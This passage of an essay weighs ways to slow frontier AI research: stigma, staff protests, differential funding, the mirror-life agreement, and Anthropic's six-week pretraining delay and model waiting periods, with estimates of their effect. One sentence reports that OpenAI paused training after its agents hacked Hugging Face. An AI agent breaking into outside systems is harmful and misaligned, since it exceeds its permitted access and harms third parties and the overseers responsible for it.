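A campaign against a line of research can succeed without convincing everyone, because researchers can hold back without sharing the campaign's aim. But those who stay away only to protect their careers may take up the topic once its reputation recovers, as climate modellers did with geoengineering.

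A planned stall also needs publicity, because campaigners have to explain why a line of research is harmful. That explanation will reach people who might want to pursue the research. Researchers drifted away from neural networks, by contrast, without anyone telling them the subject was dangerous.

### Making the work shameful

Some opponents of advanced AI hope for a moral backlash. They expect lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to make people so angry that they treat AI research as shameful. Researchers would then leave for other well-paid work, such as computer security or video games. Investors would avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons, and banks, landlords and other suppliers would refuse to deal with them. Strict laws would also be easier to pass. These opponents think AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to such disapproval because they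 are used to admiration and have little experience of being disliked.

A related argument is that individuals should not take jobs at frontier labs, even to work on safety. Its proponents say that a lab's main product is more capable AI, and that its safety research mostly helps the lab keep going. They add that anyone good enough to be hired could do useful work elsewhere.

The usual objection to stigma is that it leaves the work to people who don't mind it. Pornography, gambling and illegal drugs are all large industries despite strong disapproval. Frontier AI would be harder to develop without mainstream support, because it needs huge data centres and therefore the cooperation of many respectable businesses. But this dependence makes stigma more effective only if the disapproval spreads to those businesses.

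Stigma could also drive away a larger share of a company's safety researchers than of the researchers who make its models more capable, because people who chose to work on safety probably worry more about doing harm. As an invented example, suppose a company has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second leave, the company keeps 810 capability researchers but only 50 safety researchers.

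Some people who resigned publicly fit this pattern. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a series of departures in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. If safety teams mostly give companies an excuse to carry on, losing their members does little harm and may even slow releases, but if the teams make models safer, stigma could leave the world worse off.

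### Where researchers go when they leave

Recruitment figures show no sign that stigma is keeping researchers away. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. If stigma drove away half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, the company would still have about as many as it had a year earlier.

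That calculation understates the damage if the people who left were hard to replace, or if stigma also discouraged new recruits. The figures also don't show how fast the companies would have grown if the public liked AI more. Still, a campaign would need a very large effect to outweigh growth like this.

Researchers do respond to status and working conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, and it has also pushed its staff towards commercial products. Some researchers who had joined for open-ended science disliked the change. DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one by the third quarter of 2026. The pay and shares offered by rivals also contributed to this fall.

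Most of those people went to competitors. Over one year, Anthropic hired a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind, Nolan reports, while Meta hired about a fifth and OpenAI about a seventh. Others founded start-ups. One company's bad reputation can therefore move the research elsewhere without slowing it, so the stigma would have to cover the whole field to cause a stall.

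Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses reputation for a different purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". In an earlier talk, quoted in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), he said that after about five such messages a rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

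This account comes from Amodei and makes his company look good, and recruits had other reasons to choose Anthropic. But a company might plausibly copy a safety practice that requires little sacrifice in order to attract scarce researchers. It is much less plausible that a company would give up training powerful models for the same reason, since most of those recruits want to build them.

Amodei's method also conflicts with the campaign for stigma, which depends on making every job at a frontier lab less respectable. His method makes working at the most careful lab more respectable. Amodei concedes part of this problem, writing that his approach works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

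### Refusal by staff

In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company to end its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used AI to analyse video from drones. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract, and it published principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

The protest worked partly because meeting the demand cost Google little. The contract was tiny compared with Google's advertising income, while its engineers were expensive to replace. The employees also asked for a clear decision about a single contract, so they could easily tell whether Google had kept its word.

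Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued Project Maven without Google. In February 2025, after less than seven years, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead the development of AI amid global competition. The pledge may have kept some of the world's best AI researchers from working on weapons, but it did not stall military AI.

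Staff unease now concerns work closer to the companies' core business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

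The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were uneasy, but they asked for the government's help and did not threaten to strike. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that such measures would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Someone who believes this has little reason to stop work alone. Some lab employees who would welcome a worldwide halt similarly say they stay because their rivals would carry on.

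At some AI companies, social pressure discourages employees from warning about the work more than from doing it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study that found AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say in public.

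Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price. Employees whose wealth is in the company's shares have a strong reason not to harm the company. Once they can sell those shares, though, they can easily afford to resign, so the effect of this wealth may change over the next few years.

The letter may still have had some influence. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and promised to say more about pacing within weeks. Amodei's essay calling for slower progress came out that month. This sequence suggests that employees have most influence when some of their managers already agree with them. It does not prove that the staff changed their leaders' minds, because the leaders who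 signed may have wanted to slow down anyway.

Strikes would probably have been more effective a few years ago. AI systems now write much of the companies' code, and a company that can hand more of its research to them has less to fear from a walkout.

### Paying for protection first

Funders can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, without asking anyone to stop researching a subject. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues suggest speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Some risk-reducing technologies make a dangerous technology safer to use, some defend against it, and others replace it, as solar power can replace coal. For AI, a funder might pay for tools that repair software before attackers can use AI to break into it.

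This approach avoids some of the problems with stigma because it offers researchers money and credit instead of disapproval. It is less likely to antagonise scientists in neighbouring fields the way Drexler's supporters antagonised chemists. It can also help if the dangerous technology arrives without delay, because the defence may be ready by then.

Its main weakness is that a funder has to predict what the research will be used for, and a grant for safety can speed up the research it was supposed to overtake. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It was meant to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought in money for building larger models.

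Redirecting scientists is also expensive, as Myers found in American biomedicine. AI researchers may be easier to redirect, since safety and capability experiments can use the same model and much of the same code. But an outside funder would struggle to match AI companies' pay. Giving 100 people a stake similar to the average one at Anthropic would cost about $4 billion.

A company can move its own staff far more cheaply. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic employees are moving to safety work. That is only about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but a larger share of its researchers. Each person who moves from capability research could both slow that research and add to the work on protection.

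Nobody knows how much protection this will provide. Funding safety does not by itself slow capability research if the company hires replacements, which Anthropic could do quickly at its recent rate of growth. The approach is better evidence that money can build up a neglected field than that it can stall a popular one.

### Mirror life and early agreement

Scientists have been more successful at agreeing to avoid something nobody could yet build. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars to make DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout.

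Such a bacterium could be extremely dangerous because it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about this in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was much smaller than it appeared, and they asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for such work. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away.

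Some critics of mirror life had been interested in making it themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up after studying the risks. Critics like her are convincing because colleagues cannot easily attribute their objections to ignorance or rivalry.

Hardly anyone had to give up a career to accept the warning. Nobody had built a mirror cell, few laboratories were seriously trying to, and no company sold a product that needed one. The warning also allowed chemists to keep studying individual mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

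Since then, researchers have met to discuss which work should be off limits, including in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Philanthropic money has supported these discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Where they set the limit matters because some useful research, such as making a mirror-image version of the machinery that builds proteins, would also bring a mirror cell closer. Chemists who want that machinery have more to lose from restrictions than those who want only small molecules.

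It is too soon to say that mirror life research has stalled. If a mirror bacterium was ten years away in 2024, nobody would have built one by now even without a warning. A real test will come when a small laboratory can afford to attempt the work. By then the founders of the agreement may have retired, and a single scientist who disagrees could break it.

Frontier AI is long past the stage when this agreement was possible. The companies in Nolan's report already employ thousands of researchers, many of whom would have to give up work they are already doing. Early agreement might still be possible for a narrower kind of AI research with no products and few specialists. Scientists would have to identify the danger before investors saw the value, leaving little time to act.

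### Warnings as advertisements

A public warning about a weapon can also give someone the idea of making it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then started a biological weapons project, though it is not known to have produced a usable weapon. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan.

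The warnings in this case were especially tempting because they stressed how easy the weapons were to make. The scientists who warned about mirror life described something difficult, expensive and years away, which is less likely to interest a terrorist but might still interest a rich, patient government. Keeping quiet would have avoided that risk, but then the scientists could not have persuaded colleagues and funders they did not already know.

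For AI, the larger problem may be that warnings about a system's power also advertise it to investors, who may want to own part of a system that could transform the world. Amodei has warned about AI's dangers for years, and he complains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away. According to Fore, Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.35 trillion.

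Investors also had Anthropic's revenue to consider, so this does not prove that the warnings attracted them. AI is now so well known that few people would learn anything new from another warning. The risk that a warning will advertise its subject is greatest when the subject is obscure, which is unfortunately also when early agreement has the best chance.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also slow down openly, without relying on stigma. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes him as saying that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

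Five months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that says the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

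He wrote that no incident had forced the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, paused training for two weeks earlier in the year after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026). Anthropic's delay is therefore a clearer case of a company holding back in advance. It is also plainly deliberate restraint, and is useful here mainly for showing what one company can achieve alone.

The delay may achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be a small gain from a six-week delay.

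The estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the large training run waits, its staff can still test ideas in smaller experiments, use existing models to help, and include what they learn in the run when it starts. The company goes some weeks without a stronger model but loses less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

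| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
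| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so these estimates are not independent. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all the figures could be wrong in the same direction. The results for waiting periods also assume that the rule stays in force throughout rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has called its own wait an experiment.

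The comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact numbers. A short wait for every new model has a larger effect than one longer delay, because each model helps build the next and the wait interrupts that process every time. It still slows progress only a little, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Critics think the effort is far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the proposed speed to 85 and repeats that the driver needs to stop. Lifland is more welcoming and values the 14-day wait partly as practice, but thinks making the risk very small would take many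 years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither possible nor desirable. He hopes instead that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, which he says they have done after losing recruits to it. A delay is harder to copy than a safety team, because Anthropic's six-week delay lets any rival that keeps going gain six weeks on it, and its lead may be only a few months.

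Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after earlier temporary slowdowns that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough. He wanted pacing that was predictable, verifiable by outsiders and applied to every company at the frontier. Recruits' choices of employer and campaigners' disapproval could help build support for such an arrangement, but they wouldn't give outsiders a way to check whether a company had stopped a training run.
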